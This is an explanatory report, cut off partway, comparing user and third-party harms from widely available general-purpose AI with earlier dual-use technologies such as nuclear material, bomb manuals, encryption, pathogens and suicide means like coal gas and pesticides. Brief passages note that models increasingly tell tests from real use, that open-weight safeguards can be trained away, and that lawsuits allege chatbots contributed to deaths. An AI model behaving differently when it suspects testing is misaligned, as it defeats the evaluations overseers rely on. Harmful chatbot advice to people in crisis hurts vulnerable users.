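# Harm to users and to others from widely available general-purpose AI, compared with earlier dual-use technologies

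## Harm to oneself, harm to others and dual use

General-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek answer questions, write code, hold long conversations and act on instructions, and nearly anyone can use them. This wide access affects both the risk that people come to harm through their own use and the risk that they harm others. A mother has sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, alleging that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. Criminal groups use general-purpose AI in attacks on other people's computers, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

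Harm to oneself and harm to others involve much the same technology, but they differ in who gets hurt, whether that person accepted the risk, what the user would have done without the system, and what a government or company may rightly do about it.

### General-purpose AI and the two forms of open access

Unlike a credit-scoring model, which does one job, a general-purpose model is defined in the EU's AI Act as "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" (quoted in Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*). This breadth comes from training. Developers have a language model fill in missing words across a huge body of text, and it builds an internal representation of language that it can then use to translate, write computer code or discuss a divorce. Wang and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model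 is a poor target for rules because its uses, such as writing a children's story and screening job applicants, carry unrelated risks and share little beyond technical properties like the size of the model.

A system is openly accessible when nearly anyone can use it without proving their identity, training or purpose. Most people use such a system as an online service, through a website, an app or a programming interface that connects it to their own software. The model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can monitor traffic, change the model, close an account or add a safeguard, which is a measure that stops or limits harmful use by people who still have access.

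The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numerical parameters that training produced, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machine. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five distinctive properties of these models: broader access, more freedom to customise, the ability to run the model locally, and the developer's inability either to withdraw it or to monitor its use. Much of the benefit comes from the same properties. A hospital can use a model while keeping patient records on its own computers, and speakers of a small language can adapt one to it. But users can also train the safeguards away. Hosting sites can remove a model, which deters casual users, but copies already downloaded stay in circulation.

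Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones in capability. That lag is one measure of the adaptation buffer, the time society has to prepare between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a service is safe because its weights are private, since people also get past the safeguards on closed models.

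### Two meanings of dual use

In export law, "dual use" refers to civilian and military purposes. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (2013), in *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, applies the term to items that have civil applications as well as terrorism, military or weapons-of-mass-destruction ones. The EU's definition covers software and technology as well as physical goods. Its list of controlled items, summarised in EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, includes nuclear materials, lasers and telecommunications. Exporters must tell the authorities who the end user is and what the item is for.

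Export controls fit a public chatbot badly because they assume an exporter, a border and a named buyer. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* noted in 2024 that the EU's dual-use regulation and the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement recognised by 42 countries, left out software "generally available to the public". At that time governments had not agreed whether advanced AI counted as dual-use. A US executive order applied the term to large models, but the EU's AI Act avoided it.

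In the wider sense, dual use means that something can serve both good and harmful ends, whoever pursues them. General-purpose AI is plainly dual-use in this sense. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026), in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, found the term first in a 1993 text on weapons of mass destruction, and then in later writing concerned less with military use than with "nefarious" use in general. According to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a study of dual use in synthetic biology, a 2004 American policy report extended the concern from technologies to scientific research itself. More recently, *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* counts malicious or unethical civilian applications as misuse, just as it does military ones.

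General-purpose AI is dual use, but so are kitchen knives, so the label tells us little about how harmful a technology is. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens argue that the term describes a technology without judging it, and that any judgement depends on the users, the purpose and the setting. One of their examples is a quantum brain scanner that checks soldiers for blast injuries, a military use that few people would call bad. A further difficulty matters more for AI. Writers on dual use usually picture a malevolent outsider who turns an innocent invention against others, and that picture doesn't fit someone who confides in a chatbot during a crisis.

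### Harm to the user and third-party harm

Harm to the user means injury, illness or death of the person using the system. It includes suicide, worsened delusions and harm from bad medical or drug advice. It can be accidental or the result of self-harm, which is deliberate injury to oneself with or without intent to die. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit over an alleged accidental death, brought by parents who allege that their daughter died after ChatGPT drew up a plan for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. Third-party harm is harm to someone else caused by the user's intent, recklessness or delusion.

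Some events involve harm to both the user and others. A user whose delusions deepen over weeks of conversation and who then attacks a relative was, on one account, harmed by the system before becoming a danger to anyone. A murder followed by suicide has a victim of each kind, so a tally that records it under only one heading omits the other victim. Users can also harm others without any ill will, as when a parent follows wrong advice in treating a child.

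Harm to oneself and harm to others call for different policies. An attacker has reason to lie about the purpose of a request and to try another tool after a refusal, though fear of arrest may have some deterrent effect. Threatening a suicidal person with punishment makes no sense, but offering help may. The closest precedent for protecting suicidal users is means restriction, which makes a lethal means harder to obtain or less lethal. The standard doubt is whether people will substitute another means or tool. The possible scale of harm also differs, because one user can injure many third parties. This is an argument for restricting a capability even if hardly anyone would abuse it.

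An AI provider often cannot tell whether a user intends to harm themselves, harm someone else or do neither. A question about the dangers of a medicine may come from a nurse, a worried parent, someone in crisis or a would-be poisoner, and all four may type the same words.

### Mill's principle and its exceptions

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for treating harm to oneself and harm to others differently. He wrote that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others, and that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason. On this view, the state may stop someone from using a chatbot to plan an assault, but it must not stop an adult from using one to plan a dangerous climb.

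Mill also saw the dual-use problem. He wrote in *On Liberty* that a ban on poisons would be right if people bought them only to commit murder, but people want them for useful purposes too, so a restriction on the murderer falls on the honest buyer as well. He was willing to make sellers label the poison and record who bought it and why, but he opposed requiring a doctor's certificate from every customer. Access limits for AI, which are rules about who may use a system or capability at all, based on age, identity, purpose or country, involve much the same choice. Anderljung and Hazell call it the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*.

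Mill's principle has exceptions, which cover many of the cases that trouble people about chatbots. He applied it only to people "in the maturity of their faculties", which excludes children. He also allowed an officer to seize someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge and turn them back if there is no time for a warning, because the person does not want to fall into the river. If the danger is possible but not certain, the officer may only warn them, unless the person is a child, delirious, or too agitated to reflect.

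Philosophers call the position that grew out of this example soft paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism defines it as the view that the state may interfere for a person's own good only when it needs to find out whether that person is acting voluntarily and knowledgeably. Joel Feinberg's version, which *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson 1980) discusses, lets the state stop people from harming themselves when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or step in temporarily while that is unclear. A hard paternalist would override even an informed and settled choice.

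Soft paternalism supports protecting a minor, such as the 15-year-old whose death is the subject of a suit that Tech Justice Law, a legal advocacy group, announced in October 2026. It also supports delay, questions and offers of help for an adult in acute distress, but it does not give a general licence to intervene. Michael Cholbi, a philosopher who has written widely on suicide, observes in *Kantian paternalism and suicide intervention* that paternalism is easier to oppose in theory than in practice, since many liberals accept seat-belt laws. But in *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention*, Cholbi (2025) argues that many prevention measures fail as paternalism, because doing people good against their will is harder than clinicians recognise. He prefers measures to which the person consents. On that view, a chatbot's offer of a helpline is much easier to justify than a call to the police.

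One may object that suicide also affects others, since it bereaves families and can leave children without a parent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on suicide has a separate heading for obligations to others. If these effects count as harm to others, Mill's principle would itself allow intervention, without any appeal to paternalism. But heavy drinking also burdens relatives and hospitals, and if every such burden justified coercion, the principle would protect almost nothing. A more defensible reading gives weight to definite duties, above all to dependent children, and treats the grief of others as a strong reason to offer help but a weak reason to use force.

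A company that declines to answer a question withholds help but does not coerce anyone in Mill's sense, and the user can still look elsewhere. This makes refusals easier to justify than bans, though less so when a few firms serve most users. Providers also differ in their rules on user autonomy.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Whether a refusal prevents anything depends on what the user could do without the system. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use, usually an internet search. Suppose 10 of every 100 novices finish some harmful task with a search engine and 14 finish it with a chatbot. The uplift is four percentage points. A researcher who tested only the chatbot group and reported 14 per cent would overstate the effect of AI by the 10 points that a search engine already made possible.

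For society, the corresponding idea is marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Kapoor and colleagues built a six-step framework around it for open-weight models. To apply it to scam emails that target a named person, an analyst first specifies the threat, including who the scammers are and what resources they have. The analyst then assesses the existing risk, since such emails long predate AI, and the existing defences, such as spam filters. The next steps are to look for evidence that open models add risk these defences do not already handle, ask how easily defenders could adapt, and state the assumptions and uncertainties. The same logic applies to biology. A model that repeats facts about a pathogen that are on Wikipedia adds little risk by doing so, and facts may not be the main obstacle. Laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge, practical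 skill that people learn by doing and can hardly pass on in writing.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed seven earlier studies of misuse against the framework and found six incomplete, but they did not conclude that the risks were small. They found considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without consent, because non-experts could now produce them with models that run on a phone. They judged the added risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. That second judgement now looks less secure. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited a competition in which an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and they considered it uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

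The framework has limits, several of which Kapoor and colleagues concede. It does not weigh risks against benefits, and it cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of. Bengio and colleagues add that small increases in risk accumulate. If ten successive releases each raise a risk by 5 per cent, each looks tolerable compared with the one before, but the risk rises by 63 per cent overall.

A chatbot may also add marginal risk without providing uplift. Even if it makes nobody more skilled, it may draw in people who would never have started searching. For a user in crisis, a search engine is often the wrong baseline, because the alternative might have been a friend, a helpline or nobody at all. The chatbot could therefore harm one person and protect another.

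### What each kind of evidence can show

Arguments and models can show that a mechanism is possible and what would have to be true for it to do harm, but not how often this happens. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence as uneven, because it is robust for AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities but depends on theory, modelling and laboratory studies for risks from future capabilities.

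Randomised trials provide the best evidence of causation. Researchers assign some participants to use AI and others to use a search engine, and the difference in performance is the uplift. But researchers cannot run a trial whose outcome is a real attack or a death, so they measure a substitute, such as a written plan or a harmless laboratory task. The results are specific to the models and participants tested, and models change within months.

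Usage data can show how many conversations contain signs of suicidal thinking or delusion. They seldom show what the person did afterwards, and never what they would have done without the system. Crime records include outcomes, but only for offences that come to light, and only after a delay. The police also may not know what software an offender used.

A well-documented individual case can show in detail how a conversation went and prove that something can happen, but it cannot show how often it happens. If a billion people use AI and die by suicide at roughly the world average rate of ten per 100,000 a year, about 100,000 users will die by suicide each year even if AI has no effect. Some of them will have talked to a chatbot shortly before. Evidence from lawsuits is also limited because a complaint contains only one side's allegations until a court examines them.

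Tests of safeguards show whether a particular attempt got through a particular system. A successful attempt proves that the system has a weakness, but a tester who finds none may have missed one. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Even when a model refuses a request, this does not show that harm fell, because the person may have turned to a search engine or an open-weight model instead.

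Researchers can use historical records to track deaths or attacks for many years after a technology was restricted, including whether people switched to other means. They can rarely isolate the effect of the restriction, because laws, policing and medicine change over the same period. The relevance of this evidence to AI depends on how closely the older technology, whether a poison, a pathogen or an encryption program, resembles a general-purpose AI system in the ways that matter for harm.

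## What controls on earlier dual-use technologies achieved

Governments tried to keep several earlier technologies away from people who would use them to harm others. They did best with nuclear weapons, which need fissile material that is scarce and very hard to make. They had little success with bomb-making instructions and encryption software, which anyone with a computer can copy. Biology falls in between, because the instructions circulate but an attacker also needs the organism and the skill to work with it.

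### Nuclear technology

A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that few states could enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on an industrial scale, and that reactors, centrifuges and fuel rarely cross a border unnoticed. Governments trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can therefore count, guard and refuse to sell the materials and equipment needed to make them.

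At first, the United States also tried to control nuclear knowledge. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer's 2024 study for the research organisation RAND, describes how the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred Americans from exchanging information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy. The Soviet Union still tested its own bomb in 1949. In 1979, the US government won a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

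Losing control of the information mattered less than officials had feared. In a report to Congress on published weapons instructions, the US Department of Justice (1997) counted about 117 threats since 1970 to set off a nuclear device. Roughly half came with sketches or descriptions taken from public sources, including thrillers. The department knew of no nuclear explosion from a device built from published information.

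The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the control of nuclear material international. The five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 promised to negotiate towards disarmament and not to pass their weapons on. The other members renounced nuclear weapons and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that none of their civilian material went into bombs. In return they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five security agreements, stresses that the agency cannot punish anyone. Its board reports a breach to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise force.

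Controls on nuclear weapons have the strongest record of any case here. In the 1960s President Kennedy predicted that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons within a decade or so. Dozens of states have since had the capability, but as Vermeer notes, only ten have acquired the weapons, and South Africa later gave them up. Nobody has used one in war since 1945. The treaty was not the only reason, because alliances, expense and fear of retaliation also held states back, and Kennedy's figure was more a warning than a careful forecast.

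Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons also required decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Vermeer thinks that Atoms for Peace, an early American programme to share civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up the spread of weapons, although it also produced much of today's inspection system.

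Inspections did not catch everything. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, the Security Council imposed sanctions, and a 2015 agreement limited the programme. The United States withdrew from that agreement in 2018, and Iran reduced its compliance as American sanctions tightened. Much of the dispute has been about centrifuges, which can make both reactor fuel and weapons material. The line between civil and military nuclear work is therefore less sharp than Klyman and Piliero suggest when they credit non-proliferation partly to it.

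### Bomb-making information online

On 19 April 1995 a truck bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City. Within hours someone had posted instructions for a similar bomb on the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). That June, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a federal offence, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to teach bomb-making or distribute information about it for a criminal purpose.

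Most of the argument was about what a prosecutor would have to prove. Feinstein's first draft covered anyone who "reasonably should know" that the information would be used for a crime. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union objected that this would have made newspapers liable for describing the Oklahoma City bomb (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Senate passes bill restricting speech on bomb-making*, 1995). The version Feinstein brought to the Senate floor applied only to people who intended or knew that the information "will likely be used" for a crime. Senator Joseph Biden asked for the word "likely" to be removed, and Feinstein agreed (Congressional Record, 1995). Senator Orrin Hatch wanted "knows" removed as well, since explosives firms and universities teach people to make explosives for mining.

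The Senate passed the amendment, but House and Senate negotiators replaced it with an order for a study. The Department of Justice's report found that anyone who wanted bomb-making instructions could get them easily. The Library of Congress held at least 50 publications largely devoted to the subject, and a single website listed more than 110 texts. Some sources had no criminal purpose. A suspect in Kansas told investigators that he had worked from a true-crime article in *Reader's Digest*.

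The evidence that this material caused bombings was much weaker. Between 1985 and June 1996, federal investigators recovered instructions that suspects had obtained from the internet in at least 30 bombings and four attempts. The FBI counted about 9,750 completed bombings between 1990 and 1995, excluding firebombs, according to figures reproduced by the National Academies. Thirty is about 0.3 per cent of that total, and those 30 cases span a period almost twice as long. The true share was probably higher, because investigators cannot find a manual in a case they never solve, and few people had internet access for most of those years. The FBI also recorded an almost fourfold rise in bombing incidents between 1984 and 1994, but the department admitted that it had no data on how much of the rise, if any, came from published instructions.

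The department nevertheless saw a gap in federal law, because aiding and abetting applies only if someone goes on to commit the crime, and conspiracy requires an agreement. Because the First Amendment's protection of speech ruled out a general ban on truthful information, the department recommended a narrower offence. Congress passed a version of it in 1999, after attempts in three successive Congresses.

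The 1999 law prohibits teaching or distributing the information with the intent that somebody use it for a federal crime of violence. It also prohibits giving the information to a particular person while knowing that this person intends such a crime. Someone who posts a manual hoping that a reader will bomb a courthouse is therefore liable even without knowing who the readers are. A bookseller who is merely indifferent to what customers do is not liable, and neither is Hatch's mining instructor, unless a student has revealed a plan.

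The law let prosecutors charge people who coach a would-be bomber, with little restriction on ordinary speech, but it left bomb-making manuals legal and easy to find. Controlling the ingredients looked hard too. In testimony reprinted in the Congressional Record, the National Rifle Association argued against adding traceable particles to gunpowder. It estimated that this would lead to 27 more arrests a year, at about $2.5 million each. The association had an obvious interest in a high cost estimate, but its broader point, that bombers could switch to untagged materials, was hard to answer.

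Some of the people hurt by these manuals were their readers. Feinstein described four teenagers in Maryland who died in 1989 when a pipe bomb exploded while they were following written instructions. In 1996 two boys in Massachusetts, aged 11 and 14, were badly burned after trying something they had found on the internet. A law about criminal intent did not protect young readers like these from accidents.

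### Encryption

Until the 1970s strong encryption belonged almost entirely to governments. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages, and businesses began to need encryption to protect their data. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop the funding of such research and warned an engineering society that a symposium would break arms export rules. After Congress held hearings, the NSA started talking to universities, and from 1979 the two sides agreed on a limited security review of research. Vermeer regards this as the most successful phase of encryption policy, and it depended on the researchers' consent.

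The agreement did not last. The government classed encryption products as munitions, and companies could not export strong ones unless they set aside a spare key that the authorities could request. Meanwhile, banks, hospitals and online shops came to depend on the same technology. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon turned up abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether he had broken the Arms Export Control Act, then dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. By then nobody could recall the program, and protesters had worn T-shirts printed with the source code of another encryption algorithm.

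Two court cases weakened the legal basis for the controls. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and a federal court in California ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. An appeals panel sided with Bernstein in 1999, though the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. In a suit by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had also weakened the policy case for the controls by concluding in 1996 that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. New rules in January 2000 removed most of the export restrictions.

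Vermeer judges the results harshly. The controls probably slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but determined users, including those who most worried the security agencies, could still get it. American software firms lost sales to foreign competitors, and the controls did lasting damage to trust in the government, especially the NSA. They also made computers less secure, because engineers wrote deliberately weak "export-grade" options into technical standards, and some of these remained after the rules ended. Researchers found one in 2023 in a radio system used by emergency services.

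Export controls also work poorly when other countries sell the same thing. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement set their shared control lists by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates.

This is good evidence that the controls failed to keep encryption from the people they were aimed at, but weaker evidence that free access did no harm. Vermeer's list covers the drawbacks of restriction, not the crimes that strong encryption has since helped to conceal, and American officials kept seeking ways into encrypted messages long after 2000. Those crimes have to be weighed against the benefits of online banking and shopping, which Kapoor and Narayanan credit to the same software.

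### Biological and chemical weapons

States have banned chemical and biological weapons by treaty, but the two treaties check compliance differently. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members and an organisation that inspects their facilities and oversees the destruction of stockpiles. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and relies on states to report on themselves. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme in breach of it, which stayed secret until defectors revealed it. Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, and the Soviet case supports that conclusion. Syria, however, used chemical weapons despite the inspection system, so verification may expose a violation without preventing it.

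These treaties bind governments. The best evidence on what a private group can do comes from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that came to believe it should hasten the apocalypse. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology. Yet its repeated attempts at biological attack between 1990 and 1993 are not known to have harmed anyone, and members who accidentally exposed themselves stayed healthy. Its chemical programme was far more dangerous. In March 1995 the cult released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* puts the toll at 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured.

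The Aum Shinrikyo cult is the standard example of the importance of tacit knowledge. For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult to find out why its chemical and biological programmes fared so differently. At the study's launch, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

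*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) divides tacit knowledge into three types. Somatic knowledge is physical skill, such as using a pipette. Weak tacit knowledge consists of tricks that people could explain but seldom write down, and communal knowledge is spread across specialists in several fields. The cult's lead biologist failed at a crucial laboratory step despite having access to written protocols for it. On this account, better written advice might have supplied the weak tacit and communal knowledge, but not the somatic knowledge.

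Aum may have failed for reasons other than a lack of tacit knowledge, though. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that the cult never obtained a dangerous strain, and adds that several other obstacles would probably have defeated it anyway. *Aum Shinrikyo’s Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* attributes the cult's troubles with complex engineering to fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and a capricious leadership. A more disciplined group might have got further with the same knowledge. Bleek also warns against generalising from one very odd and often bungling organisation.

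By contrast, the anthrax letters of 2001 in the United States killed five people and infected 17 others. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reports that investigators attributed them to someone with the expertise and access to highly sophisticated laboratory equipment. That fits the view that skill and facilities are the main barrier, but two cases cannot show how high the barrier is or whether it has fallen since.

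Suppliers and the police also made a difference. Aum avoided ordering organisms from legitimate collections, presumably because the purchase could have been traced, and its attempt to steal a strain failed. Mill's poison register was based on the same idea, as is the screening of DNA orders today. According to one senior member, the arrest of three leaders for fraud in 1990 led the cult to dismantle its weapons facilities temporarily. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from a cult building and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

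### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in flu research. They wanted to learn whether the virus could start a human pandemic. That December, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

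Supporters of the panel's request argued that a published method would help a malicious expert and could encourage others to repeat the work carelessly. Opponents replied that health agencies needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that many scientists had already seen the results. Redaction also required a system for sharing the removed details with people who had a legitimate need, and none existed. In February 2012 experts meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication. In March the American panel reviewed revised manuscripts and supported publishing both, Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers appeared in full within a few months.

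The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the revised paper to *Science*, and granted one in April 2012. Flu researchers had agreed that January to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

The attempt to withhold information delayed its release, while the researchers' own agreement stopped work for a time. No known attack has drawn on either paper, but this is weak reassurance, because using them would still have required a specialist laboratory, and an attack by someone with access to one would be rare anyway.

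### Tools that find software flaws

Nobody restricted the tools that search software for weaknesses. Some, called fuzzers, feed a program unexpected input until it breaks. Others, called symbolic execution engines, work out which inputs would lead a program into each part of its code. Attackers can use the results to break into systems, and defenders can use them to fix the weaknesses.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that tools for finding software flaws have been "superhuman" for years, yet have become mainly defensive. Defenders could download them too, had money to develop them, and knew their own systems better than outsiders. Software makers also began paying people who reported flaws and got better at distributing fixes. They present this as a success for resilience, the capacity to prevent, withstand and recover from harm, whatever tool causes it.

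In the early years of the internet, self-spreading programs called worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds knocked leading shopping sites and search engines offline. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that government action to improve security might have reduced the harm.

The essay's argument is plausible, but it relies on examples and includes no figures on how attackers and defenders use the tools. It also combines the history of free flaw-finding tools with that of worms and attacks that flood a website with traffic. Those worms and flooding attacks did most of the early damage the essay describes, so the recovery shows that defences improved in general and is only indirect evidence that the free tools were safe. The benefits went first to organisations that could afford security staff, and the essay says that schools, hospitals and small government agencies remain poorly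 defended.

### Comparison with RAND's analogues

Two of Vermeer's four technologies fit well with the idea that a physical bottleneck explains why controls succeed. Nuclear technology had physical assets that governments could control, and encryption did not.

Controls on genetic engineering have had mixed results. In the 1970s, scientists worried that altered microbes might cause cancer, so they voluntarily stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Laboratories everywhere respected the pause, and participants at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on rules for resuming. In 2018, a scientist in China announced the birth of the first babies with edited genomes, in breach of Chinese regulations. Other researchers had known and had not stopped him, and he went to prison. Both kinds of work need laboratories that a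 government can inspect, but Vermeer attributes the different results to how far the people involved agreed. The earlier group was small and faced a fairly narrow safety question, while human gene editing involved more money, more people and an ethical dispute.

The internet differs from the other technologies because the US government could have controlled much of its physical infrastructure but chose to let private bodies run it. Vermeer calls the result mostly a success and rates the internet as posing no security or safety risk, by which he means that its designers foresaw none. The damage later done by computer worms suggests that there was a risk. His definition of failure also favors lightly governed technologies, since it counts only bad outcomes that result from a breach of existing controls, and a technology with few controls has few that can be breached.

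On this evidence a physical bottleneck makes control possible, but somebody still has to agree to use it. Without one, governments mostly bought delay. The cases differ in several other ways that affect the outcome:

| Case | Physical bottleneck | Ease of copying | Skill needed | Who could refuse service | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Strong | Knowledge spreads, material does not | Very high | Supplier states | Ten states acquired them |
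| Bomb-making information | Weak | Very easy | Varies | Individual publishers and website hosts | Manuals stayed available; law punishes intent or knowledge |
| Encryption | None | Very easy | Low for users | Vendors, until the code was public | Some delay at high cost, then relaxation |
| Biological weapons | Moderate | Instructions easy, practical skill hard | High | Culture collections and laboratories | Aum failed; the 2001 letters killed five |
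| Chemical weapons | Moderate | Instructions easy | High, but less dependent on tacit knowledge | Chemical suppliers | Aum killed 13 in Tokyo |
| H5N1 papers | Moderate | Easy once published | High | Journals and funders | Full publication after a delay |
| Flaw-finding tools | None | Very easy | Moderate | Nobody, once released | Mainly defensive use, after costly early years online |

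## Suicide means and suicide information before AI

Governments have also restricted things that people use to harm themselves, and the evidence on those restrictions is better than the evidence on bombs or encryption. Statistics offices count suicides by method, and several restrictions began on a known date, so researchers can compare deaths before and after. There is much less evidence on attempts to restrict information about suicide.

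### Why a barrier can save lives

Substitution would cancel the benefit of means restriction only if nearly everyone switched to something just as dangerous. Suppose 100 people in crisis would use a means that kills half of them. If it becomes unavailable, and 60 of them switch to a means that kills one in ten while the other 40 make no attempt, deaths fall from 50 to six. The restriction would save nobody if all 100 switched to an equally deadly means, and it would increase deaths if they switched to a deadlier one.

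Rubbo, Tu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)* that when a lethal means is out of reach, the crisis may pass with time, or the person may survive an attempt by a less dangerous method. Most survivors do not later die by suicide, and among people who self-harm, fewer than 5 per cent do.

*Banning highly hazardous pesticides saves the lives of young people* (2023) describes many pesticide deaths in poorer countries as impulsive acts by people who did not intend to die. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* (2010) reports that suicides in Samoa rose after a toxic weedkiller came into use and fell after the government banned it, but suicide attempts did not rise and fall in the same way. This suggests that the ban reduced deaths mainly because more people survived their attempts.

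Some people do switch to another site when one is protected. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) cites research on physical barriers at places where people had died by suicide. Deaths fell by 86 per cent at the protected sites and rose by 44 per cent at unprotected ones, and deaths of that kind fell by 28 per cent overall.

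### Britain's gas supply

In the early 1960s, the gas piped into British homes was poisonous and was involved in a large share of suicides. Suppliers then gradually made it safe. *The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) examined suicide rates in England and Wales and in Scotland from 1960 to 1971. Gas suicides fell in every age and sex group as the gas became less toxic. Kreitman checked whether changes in how officials classified deaths could explain the fall, and judged that neither better psychiatric services nor the work of voluntary agencies could have produced it.

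Clarke and Mayhew (1988) report in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* that total suicides in England and Wales also fell, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicide was increasing in most of Europe. As criminologists, they wanted to know whether removing an opportunity prevents an act or merely moves it elsewhere.

The loss of gas as a method of suicide in Britain prevented some deaths and shifted others to different methods. Lester reports in *Controlling Crime Facilitators* that between 1958 and 1977, gas suicides in England and Wales fell from 2,637 to eight, while suicides by all other methods rose from 2,661 to 3,936. Even if all 1,275 extra deaths were substitutions, they offset just under half of the reduction. Later writers have sometimes oversimplified this. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides* says the British decline came without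 compensatory increases in other methods, but Kreitman reported that other methods had generally increased, and markedly in some groups.

The Dutch experience is harder to interpret. Gas suicides almost disappeared in the Netherlands between 1962 and 1973, yet the overall suicide rate rose by 31 per cent, according to figures that Lim and colleagues collected. Clarke and Mayhew, in *Crime as Opportunity*, argue that suicides by other methods were rising anyway in both the Netherlands and Scotland, and that this hid the benefit of safer gas. Lester's regression analysis found signs that people in the Netherlands had switched to other methods, while a similar analysis found none in Scotland. The argument depends on what would have happened to Dutch suicides if the gas had stayed poisonous, which nobody can observe.

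Lim and colleagues examined 29 restrictions on gases, pesticides and medicines to see whether suicides by other methods rose as suicides by the restricted poison fell. Under full substitution, each fall would be matched by an equal rise, giving a slope of −1. The slope they found was −0.06, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This counts against full substitution, but changes in other methods varied more than twice as widely as changes in the restricted one, which could have hidden partial substitution. The comparison also did not account for trends that had begun before each restriction.

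A country's suicide rate can fall without falling in every group. In the 1990s, emission rules made another source of poisonous gas less dangerous in England and Wales. Suicides involving it fell in all age groups, and the overall suicide rate fell too. But researchers using national statistics for 1987 to 1998 found no change in the total suicide rate among young men or young women, who had turned to a different method.

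### Smaller packs of a painkiller

In September 1998 the British government limited how many tablets of a common painkiller a shop could sell in one pack. Anyone could still visit a second shop, so this was a much weaker barrier than changing the gas supply.

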